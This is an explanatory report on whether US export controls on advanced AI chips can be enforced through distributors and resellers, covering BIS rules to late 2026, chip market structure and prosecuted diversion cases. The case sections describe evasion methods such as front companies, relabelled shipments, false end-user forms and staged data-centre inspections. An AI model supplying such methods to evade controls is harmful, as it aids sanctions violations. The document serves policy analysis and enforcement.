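# Can export controls on AI chips be enforced through distributors and resellers?

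## The controls and what it means to enforce them

United States export controls forbid anyone to sell the most capable AI chips to China and some other destinations without a licence. The first of these rules dates from October 2022. Many of the chips reach their users through server builders, distributors and resellers in other countries, and some end up where the rules forbid. Export officials use the term "diversion" when a controlled item moves to a forbidden user, place or use after a sale that looked permitted. US policy relies heavily on the intermediate sellers to prevent diversion.

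### AI chips and why their number matters

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models. It does many simple multiplications at once, which make up most of the computation in a neural network. Nvidia's H100, H200 and newer B200 are the best known, and AMD's MI325X competes with the H200. A single chip can run a small model, but training a leading model takes many thousands of chips running together in a data centre for weeks or months, and serving it to the public takes even more. The number of chips a buyer can get therefore matters as much as whether it can get any. A university group could do useful research with fifty smuggled H200s, while a company with fifty thousand could train its own large models.

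Governments that want to slow a rival's AI work have few things to control besides chips, because data and trained models are files that are easy to copy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that set computing power apart: it is detectable, because big training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity; excludable, because a government can restrict who gets the chips; and quantifiable, because one can count operations.

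China's developers have also depended on foreign hardware. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counted 22 notable AI models developed wholly in China by 2025 for which the training hardware was known. Only two had used Chinese chips. That figure is nearly two years old, and by August 2026 Chinese-made chips dominated the Chinese market, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

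### What US law forbids

The legal basis for the controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules on exporting goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS decides what is on the control list, rules on licence applications with other agencies, and investigates violations. It is a small agency for this work, with a total budget of $191 million in 2025. BIS had $55 million a year for enforcing export controls, while CNAS estimated that smugglers had probably made about $140 million from three reported cases.

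The most relevant categories on the control list are 3A090, which covers the chips themselves, and 4A090, which covers computers that contain them, so a server full of H200s needs a licence just as a loose H200 does. BIS grades chips mainly by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs just under 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

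A licence is BIS's permission for a described transaction. Officials review some applications case by case and others under a "presumption of denial", which in practice means that the answer is nearly always no. Whether a seller needs a licence depends on several things at once:

- **Destination.** The strictest treatment applies to Macau and to the countries under a US arms embargo, which BIS calls Country Group D:5. China is in that group, and for these purposes Hong Kong counts as China.
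- **Headquarters.** Since 17 November 2023 a seller has needed a licence to supply a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's, in one of those places, wherever the company itself operates. BIS had to repeat this in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), because exporters had asked whether the requirement still applied.
- **Identity.** The Entity List names organisations to which nobody may sell controlled goods without a licence. In September 2025 BIS extended the list to companies that listed organisations own by half or more, then suspended the extension. By the terms of a notice in the Federal Register (2025), it was due to return after 9 November 2026.

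The EAR also cover what happens to a chip after it leaves the United States. Re-export, meaning shipment from one foreign country to another, needs a licence on the same terms as export, as does a transfer from one owner to another within a country. A reseller in Kuala Lumpur with no American staff or office breaks US law if it ships H200s to Shenzhen without a licence. The "foreign direct product rule" extends the EAR to goods made abroad with American technology, even if they never enter the United States. This includes the H200, which TSMC makes in Taiwan. Liability for diversion often depends on what a seller knew or had strong reason to suspect.

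### The rules from 2022 to December 2026

BIS released the first chip rule on 7 October 2022. Nvidia responded by making versions for the Chinese market with slower chip-to-chip connections, which kept them under the limits. A year later BIS closed that gap with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and added the headquarters test. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed that decision about three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

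The Biden administration tried to widen the controls in January 2025, when BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with terms that varied by country. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce it.

The larger change came in December 2025, when President Trump decided to allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS put the decision into law on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second moved from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The H200 and the MI325X fit within both limits; the B200 does not. The conditions are heavy:

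- The exporter must show that the sale will not delay any American customer's order.
- The total processing performance of a product sent to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received of the same product.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment.
- The exporter must report how the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, including any who would use the chips over the internet.

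The new policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States first, and the US government collects a 25% tariff when they do. If a distributor or reseller outside the United States applies to re-export H200s to China, BIS still presumes denial.

Few chips shipped at first. Companies applied to sell 3.4 million, and BIS had approved more than 879,000 by May 2026, according to congressional records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records marked all the approved chips "Approved, not shipped". In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). Beijing let in the first deliveries in August under its own import licences.

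Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping them and gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Reuters had also reported that some 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, since $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 100,000 chips even at $25,000 each. Whatever the true number, the Chinese government had become an obstacle to legal sales, alongside the American government.

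The latest rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and targets two routes around the existing controls. One is through foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, so that no chip has to enter China. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H200s. The other route is physical diversion through third countries. BIS judged the risk higher than normal in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and now requires licences for advanced chips going to any of the five unless the buyer is an American company or its subsidiary.

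In December 2026, then, the position for chips in the controlled categories is as follows.

| Transaction | Treatment by BIS |
|---|---|
| H200-class chip, exported from the United States to a user in China | Licence needed; case-by-case review if the exporter meets the conditions |
| H200-class chip, re-exported to China from a third country | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
| B200 or better, to China by any route | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
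| Any of these chips, to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
| Any of these chips, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence needed, unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States |
| Any of these chips, to a data centre anywhere that supplies Chinese companies above the threshold | Licence needed |

A Chinese company can lawfully buy an H200 this month if it has permission from the US and Chinese governments and finds a supplier willing to ship, but Nvidia is currently unwilling. It has no realistic lawful way to buy a B200. Demand for diverted chips is therefore likely to concentrate on the newest ones, though some demand for diverted H200s may persist while Beijing restricts imports.

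### Three meanings of "enforced"

People who disagree about whether the controls can be enforced are often using the word differently.

In the strictest sense, the controls are enforced only if no chip gets through. A single proven case is enough to fail this standard, and there have been many. CNAS estimated that around 140,000 chips got through to China in 2024, with a very wide margin of error. Hardly any law meets this standard, and it is used mainly as rhetoric, by critics who want to show that the controls have failed and by companies that want to show that stricter duties would be pointless.

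In a more modest sense, enforcement means making diversion slow and expensive. A buyer who must go through three shell companies, pay well over the list price, wait months and do without the maker's technical support gets less computing power for its money. Evidence of this would appear in prices, delays and order sizes. Some of the existing evidence is discouraging. Several Chinese resellers and start-ups told reporters in 2024 that getting controlled chips was straightforward, though resellers have an obvious interest in sounding reliable.

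The third meaning is that too few chips get through to matter. Policymakers need this one, but it is the hardest to test because it requires both an estimate of how many chips are smuggled and a view of what the controls are for. Whether smuggled chips matter also depends on how many China obtains lawfully. BIS had approved 879,000 by May 2026, about six times CNAS's central estimate of a year's smuggling. If most of those were delivered, smuggled H200s would add little to China's total, and the diverted chips that mattered would be the better ones BIS does not license.

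A rise in the price smugglers charge does not by itself show that fewer chips are arriving, because buyers who are rich and in a hurry may still buy large quantities. A low price does not show that many chips are arriving either, because lawful supply or Chinese chips may be meeting most of the demand.

### The argument for working through sellers

Ansari observes that the controls presuppose abilities they do not themselves provide, among them the ability to check who is using a chip after its sale and to notice when it moves through a third country. BIS cannot post an inspector in every warehouse in Southeast Asia. The companies that sell the chips are already there, they handle the orders, and they have something to lose. The case for enforcing the controls through them needs six premises:

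1. Sales pass through few enough sellers that a government can lay duties on them.
2. Those sellers can tell who will end up with the goods.
3. They have reason to look, and to refuse a sale when they do not like what they find.
4. Somebody notices diversion when it happens.
5. Governments can punish those responsible wherever they are.
6. What still gets through is too little to defeat the purpose of the controls.

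Strength in one premise can sometimes make up for weakness in another. If a careful seller cannot recognize a well-built shell company, the controls might still work, provided that investigators later find the missing servers and the people behind the scheme face prison. If investigators are also unlikely to find the servers, the controls rely on little more than the seller's caution. The final premise also does not follow from the other five. Even if sellers turned away nearly every suspicious customer, a few very large orders could still account for most of the diverted chips.

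The six need to hold perfectly only if "enforced" means that no chip gets through. Under the other two meanings, enforcement is a matter of degree, and the degree may differ between a small reseller with a few dozen servers and a multinational server builder listed on an American stock exchange.

The closest comparison is the trade in Western microelectronics to Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The United States and its allies banned sales to Russia of parts that manufacturers had long sold through distributors around the world, and traders in third countries began to re-export them. Most of those parts were far cheaper and more widely sold than AI chips, so the controls were probably harder for sellers to enforce, but there are now several years of customs records and prosecutions to learn from.

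## Who sells AI chips to whom

The first premise is that there are few enough sellers for a government to impose obligations on them. This is largely true of the companies that design the chips and build the servers. It is much less true of resellers, and a buyer who wants to stay hidden is likely to use a reseller.

### From designer to end user

An H200 chip may be sold several times before it reaches a small data centre in Kuala Lumpur. Nvidia designs the chip, has TSMC make it and sells it to a server builder, often as one of eight chips on a shared circuit board called a baseboard. The builder adds processors, memory, power supplies and cooling. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE as examples of such builders. The builder may sell the finished server to a distributor, a wholesaler that holds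 stock and extends credit in many countries. The few major distributors include TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. Distributors rarely deal with end users. They sell to resellers, and a reseller in Kuala Lumpur then sells the server to the data centre.

Many chips reach the buyer through a short chain of sellers. A company the size of Microsoft can buy from Nvidia directly or have a contract manufacturer such as Taiwan's Foxconn assemble servers for it. A mid-sized cloud company might order from Dell. The chain is longest for small buyers. Avellar and Grunewald describe the resellers who serve them as a network of many small firms spread around the world.

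### How concentrated the market is

Nvidia's share of the AI chip market depends on how it is measured. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) put it at about three-fifths of AI computing power in November. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, which covers chips shipped in the last quarter of 2025, gives a similar figure of 65.5%. Nvidia's share of revenue was higher, at 83% from 2023 to 2025, according to a JPMorgan report described in East Money's *摩根大通分析师：英伟达AI算力合约份额从83%降至39%* (2026).

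These figures understate Nvidia's importance to export controls. Most of the remaining computing power is in chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, attributes every Google chip made by the end of 2025 to Google, which rents its chips out but had not sold any by then. No distributor handles those chips. If Google's, Amazon's and Huawei's chips are excluded, Nvidia accounts for 93% of the computing power shipped in Voronoi's figures and AMD for the other 7%.

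Google's chips have since begun to reach outside buyers. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of them in late 2025 and early 2026. According to the JPMorgan report, Nvidia accounts for only 39% of the computing power that leading AI developers have contracted to buy. But sales that large go to well-known companies with known addresses, so the chips that move through resellers will probably be mostly Nvidia's for the foreseeable future.

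Ownership of AI chips is also concentrated. Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle, the five largest "hyperscalers" (companies that run enormous data centres), held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They own about 60% of the computing power in Nvidia's chips. Excluding what xAI and the chip rental company CoreWeave own, roughly a quarter of Nvidia's total remains, and nobody has a full list of its owners. Dozens of smaller rental companies, known as neoclouds, may own most of it.

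No public filing shows how much Nvidia sells through each channel. Nvidia calls everyone it invoices a "direct customer", including distributors, server builders, cloud companies and AI developers. Three unnamed direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of its revenue in the six months to 26 July 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). Epoch AI notes that the largest direct customers are generally server builders and other intermediaries.

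Nvidia, which divides its data-centre revenue by type of buyer, reported $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion, or 56%, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The other $47.5 billion, nearly triple the figure a year earlier, came from smaller clouds, industry and other businesses. Much of that still came from large orders by well-known firms. Resellers have probably handled less than the one-fourth of Nvidia's computing power that the biggest owners don't hold, since many neoclouds buy directly from Nvidia or from a server builder.

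In 2024, Nvidia sold about 2.7 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. A quarter of that is 675,000, nearly five times CNAS's central estimate of the number smuggled to China that year. A government could therefore supervise the sellers of three-quarters of all AI chips and still miss most of the smuggling.

### Who knows the final customer

Buying fifty thousand chips anonymously is hard. Epoch AI estimates that each H100 or H200 needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the other computing equipment, so the buyer must find more than 70 megawatts of power and a large enough building. Nvidia often knows such customers well, and it finances some of them. In August 2026 it agreed to guarantee part of the lease and power payments for a campus in Pike County, Ohio, that will house Nvidia hardware for OpenAI, so it knows the user and location of those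 chips years before it ships them.

An order for ten servers needs only about 120 kilowatts, which a buyer can rent in an existing data centre. The reseller knows who paid, the distributor knows the reseller, the server builder knows the distributor, and Nvidia knows the builder. The distributor may also have a form on which the reseller has named an end user. Any customer name that reaches Nvidia came from the reseller, and each firm above the reseller has mostly taken it on trust.

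Nvidia itself relies on estimates to work out who its end customers are. It reports revenue by region according to where the direct customer is headquartered, and warns that the end customer and the shipping address may be elsewhere. Customers headquartered in China and Hong Kong accounted for $7.9 billion of revenue in the quarter to July 2026, but this is a poor guide to how many chips went there. In its *Segment Information* for the year to January 2026, Nvidia estimates that 76% of the data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe. It bases its estimates of indirect customers' purchases on purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data. These methods are good enough to show investors how much revenue depends on Microsoft, but they would not identify ten servers in Malaysia. CNAS found that American chip companies often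 do not know where their chips end up.

Even in a short supply chain, the seller may not be told who the real customer is. In October 2024 Lenovo sold 60 H100 baseboards, enough for up to 480 chips, to a company called Hao Global for $10.8 million. The buyer's side told Lenovo's compliance staff in the United States that the end user was American, but the real customer was in Shenzhen, according to The Wire China, which drew on court documents. A logistics company collected the goods from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina, so the sale appeared to be an ordinary domestic one.

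### Chips already in use

AI chips can be resold after they reach an end user, and the new seller may be a company that has never sold hardware before. If a neocloud goes bankrupt, for example, its servers may be sold by a liquidator who doesn't know about the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, AI hardware generally lasts several years, and many chips from 2023 or earlier are probably still running. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s.

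The market for used advanced chips is probably still small, because owners want to keep them. Epoch AI assumed in its estimate of CoreWeave's fleet that the company would retire no chips in 2026, because demand for older chips was so strong. Supply should grow as owners replace the many chips they bought in 2024 and 2025. Used B200s would probably matter most, and obligations that apply only to established distributors would not cover the people selling them.

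### An AI server and an ordinary component

Ordinary microelectronics have a much looser supply chain. The LM317, for example, is a voltage regulator, which keeps the voltage in a circuit steady. It dates from the 1970s, several manufacturers make it, and engineers use it in products ranging from battery chargers to laboratory equipment. Catalogue distributors such as DigiKey and Mouser sell it online, one at a time or by the thousand.

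Semafor reported a price of around $300,000 for an eight-chip H100 server in China in 2024. Liu's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* described a Chinese appliance company's order for 300 such servers at $120 million, or $400,000 each. The weight below is for Nvidia's own model, the DGX H100.

| | LM317 voltage regulator | Server with eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Usually under $1 in bulk | About $300,000 to $400,000 in 2024 |
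| Weight | About 2 grams in a common package | About 130 kilograms |
| Number sold | Probably many millions a year | At most about 340,000 in 2024, if every Hopper chip went into one |
| Sellers | Several manufacturers, many catalogue distributors and countless small traders | A limited number of server builders, a few major distributors and many resellers |
| After-sales support | None; the data sheet is enough | Software updates, spare parts and repairs |

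The difference in price matters most for customer checks. Suppose a proper check on a buyer costs $2,000 in staff time and database fees. That adds half a percent to the cost of one $400,000 server, but it is twenty times the value of a $100 order of voltage regulators. Record-keeping is also more practical for AI servers because there are fewer of them. According to customs data cited by CNAS, $570 million of American chips went from China to Russia in 2022, up from $51 million a year earlier. If those parts averaged $5 each, there were 114 million of them. The same money would buy about 1,400 AI servers, few enough to list by serial number in a spreadsheet.

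Sellers can also notice signs of smuggling when customers ask for support. A faulty voltage regulator is thrown away, but the owner of a large AI cluster regularly needs replacement parts and help with faults. Someone who asks for a repair may have to give a serial number and an address. Smuggled servers can run without the maker's help, especially if a local firm learns to repair them, but their owners bear more of the cost of repairs.

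AI chips should therefore be much easier to control than the parts that went to Russia, though there are two good reasons to doubt that the advantage is that large.

The high price of AI chips makes diversion worth the trouble. CNAS reported that smuggled chips in 2024 were not much more expensive than chips bought legally in the United States, which suggests modest percentage margins. But a broker who kept only 5% of a $120 million order would make $6 million. Bulk is not much of an obstacle either, because air freight on a 130-kilogram crate is trivial compared with a price of $400,000. Smugglers can also carry the chips without the server. Semafor relayed a Wall Street Journal report of a Chinese student who took six Nvidia chips through Singapore customs for $600, when each chip was worth tens of thousands of dollars. Filling a data centre this way would be slow, though. The newest systems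 are harder to move discreetly because they are sold as racks of 72 chips that weigh more than a tonne, but B200s also come in eight-chip servers.

It is also unclear how many resellers bring restricted chips into China. Semafor counted more than 70 distributors openly advertising what they claimed were Nvidia's restricted chips in China. CNAS found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces. Among listings that gave stock, the average was about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for separate cards. CNAS considered these data patchy and probably unreliable, and several sellers may have been advertising the same stock. The counts also cover sellers at the end of the supply chain, who may not be the firms that bring the chips into the country. Chinese universities and research institutes did obtain restricted Nvidia chips from resellers, some inside Super Micro and Dell servers, according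 to Reuters' *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro, Dell servers*.

At the reseller level, the trade in AI servers looks much like the trade in ordinary components, and some of the same firms work in both. Arrow, for example, is a major distributor of both. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that following every chip's full paper trail is not feasible, because it would cross many jurisdictions and require access to foreign companies' records.

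Ordinary components have no supplier that everyone in the trade depends on. If one maker of voltage regulators refuses to supply a trader, the trader can buy an equivalent from another. But a reseller of advanced AI servers depends, through one or two intermediaries, on Nvidia or AMD. These companies could require server builders and distributors to check whom they sell to and to pass the same terms down the chain, as CNAS recommended in 2025. In July 2026, the *AI Chips Fact Sheet* from C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, still found gaps in enforcement and called for stronger, consistently enforced verification by intermediaries.

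The first premise therefore holds for perhaps a few dozen designers, builders and large distributors. BIS could not supervise the resellers one by one, but it could hold those larger firms responsible for their choice of resellers. That would hurt honest trade, since a distributor that must vouch for every reseller may drop the small ones, leaving the universities and start-ups that buy from them with fewer suppliers.

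## Diversion and how the court cases describe it

Whether a distributor can vouch for its resellers depends on what a dishonest order looks like to the seller. American court records now describe several such orders in detail. Diversion begins with a sale that seems lawful, so at least one company has the chance to refuse the order.

### Diversion and its neighbours

Processors can also be smuggled without such a sale. *Chip Export Control* (Harithas, 2024) describes a case from March 2023 at Gongbei, a crossing from Macau into mainland China. Customs officers noticed a man's ill-fitting clothes and strange walk, and found 239 computer processors wrapped around his stomach and legs. The seller may have done nothing wrong, and a better customer check might not have stopped the smuggler.

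"Smuggling" has a broader meaning in US criminal law. It covers any export that a person knows to be illegal, as well as buying, selling or hiding the goods beforehand, according to the summary of the law in Fox's *Criminal Complaint* (2025), a sworn statement by a BIS agent. Prosecutors therefore usually charge diversion as smuggling too, although the longest sentences, up to 20 years, are under the Export Control Reform Act.

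Lawful transshipment and diversion can follow the same route. Goods often pass through a third country because the maker has a warehouse there or an airline has a hub there. Shipping a server from California through Taiwan to a data centre in Japan does not break a rule because of the route, but it is diversion if the data centre was never going to receive the server.

Chinese companies also own many controlled chips that they bought before the relevant ban. Rumours of the October 2022 controls gave buyers time to stock up. Between the H20's introduction in 2024 and the halt to its sale in April 2025, China imported almost $18 billion of that chip, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Much of that was probably ordinary demand rather than stockpiling, and all of it was legal. Finding an A100, the chip that preceded the H100, in a Shenzhen server room therefore doesn't prove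 diversion unless the date of its sale is known. Nor is it diversion when a Chinese company rents computing power abroad, since the chips stay with their owner. However, the rule of November 2026 limits what sellers may knowingly supply for that purpose.

### From purchase to delivery

*Chip Export Control*, Harithas's report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, divides evasion into four stages. The first is the purchase, through a front company or from a small reseller with surplus stock and little experience of checking customers. Next the goods must pass customs, often under a false description. They then leave port, perhaps with a small courier that inspects less than the big carriers do. Finally they travel through one or more third countries, changing hands and paperwork on the way. Harithas calls this last stage transshipment,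 using the term only for the dishonest kind.

The study lists eleven tactics, with a grade for each one's chance of evading detection. Carrying chips on the body gets a poor grade, shell companies get medium to high, and buying from small resellers and shipping through several countries both get high. The grades are Harithas's own judgement, and much of the supporting material comes from the drug trade. The study came out in April 2024, before any of the prosecutions described below.

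Its main conclusion is that governments should concentrate on the purchase and the first port, because a shipment becomes much harder to trace once it has left. That favours enforcement through sellers. Harithas argues less convincingly that the odds of evasion rise almost exponentially with the length and complexity of the route. If each border carries a 10% risk of discovery, a smuggler who crosses four has a 34% chance of getting caught, so a longer route should make evasion harder. Extra steps help only if they hide the earlier ones or let the smuggler choose borders where the risk is close to zero. Harithas does note that smugglers can choose weak borders, and concedes that one badly forged document can ruin the operation.

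The stages also include deceiving customs at the first port, which is necessary only when the chips leave the United States under a false description. If the seller believes that a company in Southeast Asia is the real customer, the servers can leave under an accurate description, and the only false statement is the name of the end user. Since the known cases depend so heavily on that statement, the clearest way to sort them is by who the false customer was.

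### A property company in Florida

Prosecutors allege that Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, two owners of Janford Realtor, LLC, of Tampa, Florida, used the company as a front to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Despite its name, the company never took part in a property deal. Prosecutors also charged Jing Chen, a Chinese citizen on a student visa, and Brian Raymond, whose electronics company in Alabama allegedly supplied the chips. The group received more than $3.89 million from China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025).

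Two shipments allegedly took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Investigators stopped two more, one with ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one with 50 H200s. The A100 is an older chip, and Epoch AI counts 400 of them as equal to 126 H100s. If each supercomputer held eight H100s, the blocked shipments contained 130 newer chips, with slightly more computing power than the 400 A100s that got through.

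The supplier's check on its customer was the safeguard that should have worked. A few minutes' research would have raised the question of why a property company needed hundreds of AI chips and where it planned to install them. But the supplier's owner is one of the defendants and, if the allegations are true, was best placed to ask but did not want to. The firms that sold to the supplier, an Alabama electronics company, would have seen a domestic purchase by an American business, which requires no export licence.

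Homeland Security Investigations, the Defense Criminal Investigative Service and BIS investigated the case together. When it announced the arrests, the Justice Department did not say what had first drawn the agencies' attention. The arrests came in November 2025, at least ten months after the last successful shipment and 26 months after the alleged conspiracy began.

### Straw buyers and new labels

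A straw buyer purchases goods in its own name for somebody else. In Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation run from Texas, straw buyers told suppliers that chips were for users in the United States, or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand, where exports needed no licence at the time. One of them, Hao Global, bought 60 H100 baseboards from Lenovo in October 2024. The company and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty a year later. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, and more than $50 million was wired from China to pay for them.

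The $160 million includes attempted exports. Epoch AI, relying on the plea agreement, counts 1,776 H100s as having reached China. At the price Lenovo charged, those would have cost about $40 million. Most of the $160 million may therefore represent failed attempts or chips not confirmed to have reached China.

Prosecutors have also charged Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, and Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York. Hsu pleaded guilty, but the claims against Yuan and Gong are allegations. Much of the detail comes from Tyler Fox, the BIS agent who swore the affidavit against Yuan.

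According to Fox, the chips went to warehouses in the New York area, where workers stuck "Sandkyan" labels over Nvidia's. Fox found no sign that a company called Sandkyan existed. The export paperwork described the goods as adapters.

Several safeguards should have caught this. The seller's safeguard was a form on which the buyer names the end user and the purpose, but such a form is of little use unless somebody verifies it. After BIS detained one shipment, a member of the group explained in a chat how to fill in the forms, naming an American end user and giving scientific simulations as the purpose. One batch of 85 A100s had a buyer in Singapore, a seller in Massachusetts, a nominal shipper in Colorado and a delivery address at Yuan's office in Virginia. Anybody who saw all four together would have had reason to ask questions, but each company probably saw only some of them.

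The government's own safeguard was the electronic record that exporters must file for every valuable shipment. From 12 March 2025, a New York shipping company filed exports of "adapters" to an air-freight facility near Toronto, each marked as needing no licence. A single visit to the supposed exporter's Colorado address found a shared office where nobody had heard of it. The filings accumulated for about two months before agents searched for them, because the agents had no reason to look up that shipper until May.

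An interview on 10 May 2025 exposed the group, when a logistics company's representative told agents about 14 pallets in a New Jersey warehouse and 26 more on the way. Two days later, an undercover agent who spoke Mandarin watched two workers change the labels and asked why. One replied that it was for export purposes and that they probably shouldn't discuss it.

Agents removed the goods the next day. The intended recipients concluded that the undercover agent had stolen them, offered $1 million for their return, and sent six people with an inventory to check that nothing was missing. They paid, and on 28 May three trucks arrived to collect the goods. BIS then openly detained everything: 91 H200 baseboards, enough for 728 chips, and some A100 equipment, worth about $30.3 million in all. An employee of Yuan's company, who was already talking to the agents, also led them to the 85 A100s.

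Fox dates the conspiracy to November 2023, so it had run for about 18 months. Its front companies were flimsy. In a document that Fox quotes, the group worried that one of them "cannot stand up to in-depth scrutiny by BIS" and suggested building it a simple website. Even modest customer checks would have exposed such a company, which is mildly encouraging. But the weak fronts also suggest that sellers had seldom looked closely at the group, and later groups may prepare theirs more carefully.

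A Houston trial, apparently part of Gatekeeper, was due to begin in June 2026. The defence argued that the government's dealings with Nvidia and China might prove its client innocent, since President Trump had announced the H200 sales within hours of the charges, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial*. The judge, Kenneth Hoyt, postponed the trial without setting a new date. In the same order, he withdrew an earlier demand for internal White House records, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). Prosecutors maintain that the chips needed a licence in 2025, regardless of later policy changes.

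### A shell company abroad

An American seller can look up a company in Florida more easily than one in Southeast Asia. According to CNAS, most of the Chinese chip sellers whom reporters interviewed said they used overseas shell companies. A shell that also rents space in a data centre can show visitors working machines in a real building.

The Chinese appliance company's $120 million order for 2,400 H100s was probably of this kind. The news site The Information reported the order, which involved a broker who called himself William. According to a passage that Epoch AI quotes, the order was so large that Nvidia required an on-site inspection to check that the equipment was properly installed. Nvidia's staff were unlikely to have approved an installation in China, so the servers were presumably in a permitted country on the day of the visit. Epoch AI nevertheless counts all 2,400 chips as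 diverted.

The inspection should have worked as a safeguard, but it may have failed because it had a different purpose. An engineer who checks the cabling and cooling can confirm that a server exists and runs, but not where it will be a month later. A buyer who needs to pass only one visit can rent the space just for that visit. Nothing in the public record suggests that an authority stopped the order. A reporter exposed it, and the evidence is weaker than in the court cases because nobody involved has testified under oath and a broker gains by seeming able to deliver.

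The stronger cases also repeatedly involve Southeast Asia. Hsu's chips passed through Singapore and Malaysia. In October 2026, agents arrested a California technology executive over $300 million of servers that prosecutors say went to China through the same two countries, according to Uko's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (2026). Singapore is also prosecuting a case that began with three arrests over servers worth $390 million.

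### Insiders at the server builder

In the largest case, prosecutors allege that people at the server builder recruited the false customer themselves. Prosecutors charged three men in March 2026. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, director and senior vice president of Super Micro. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed sales in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer". The indictment does not name Super Micro, which is not a defendant, but the company confirmed its connection with all three men in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

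The scheme began around October 2023, according to the indictment. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They allegedly told executives of a Southeast Asian firm, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers containing H100, H200 and B200 chips as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. False documents named Company-1 as the end user (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*).

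Company-1 bought $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025, and news reports often describe that whole amount as smuggled. Prosecutors give a value for the servers that reached China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million of American-assembled servers allegedly went there. For the whole period, prosecutors say only that Company-1 could not have stored or used what it was buying and that "most" of it went to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of servers reached China.

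As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, an account based on the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly controlled access during the audits, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space.

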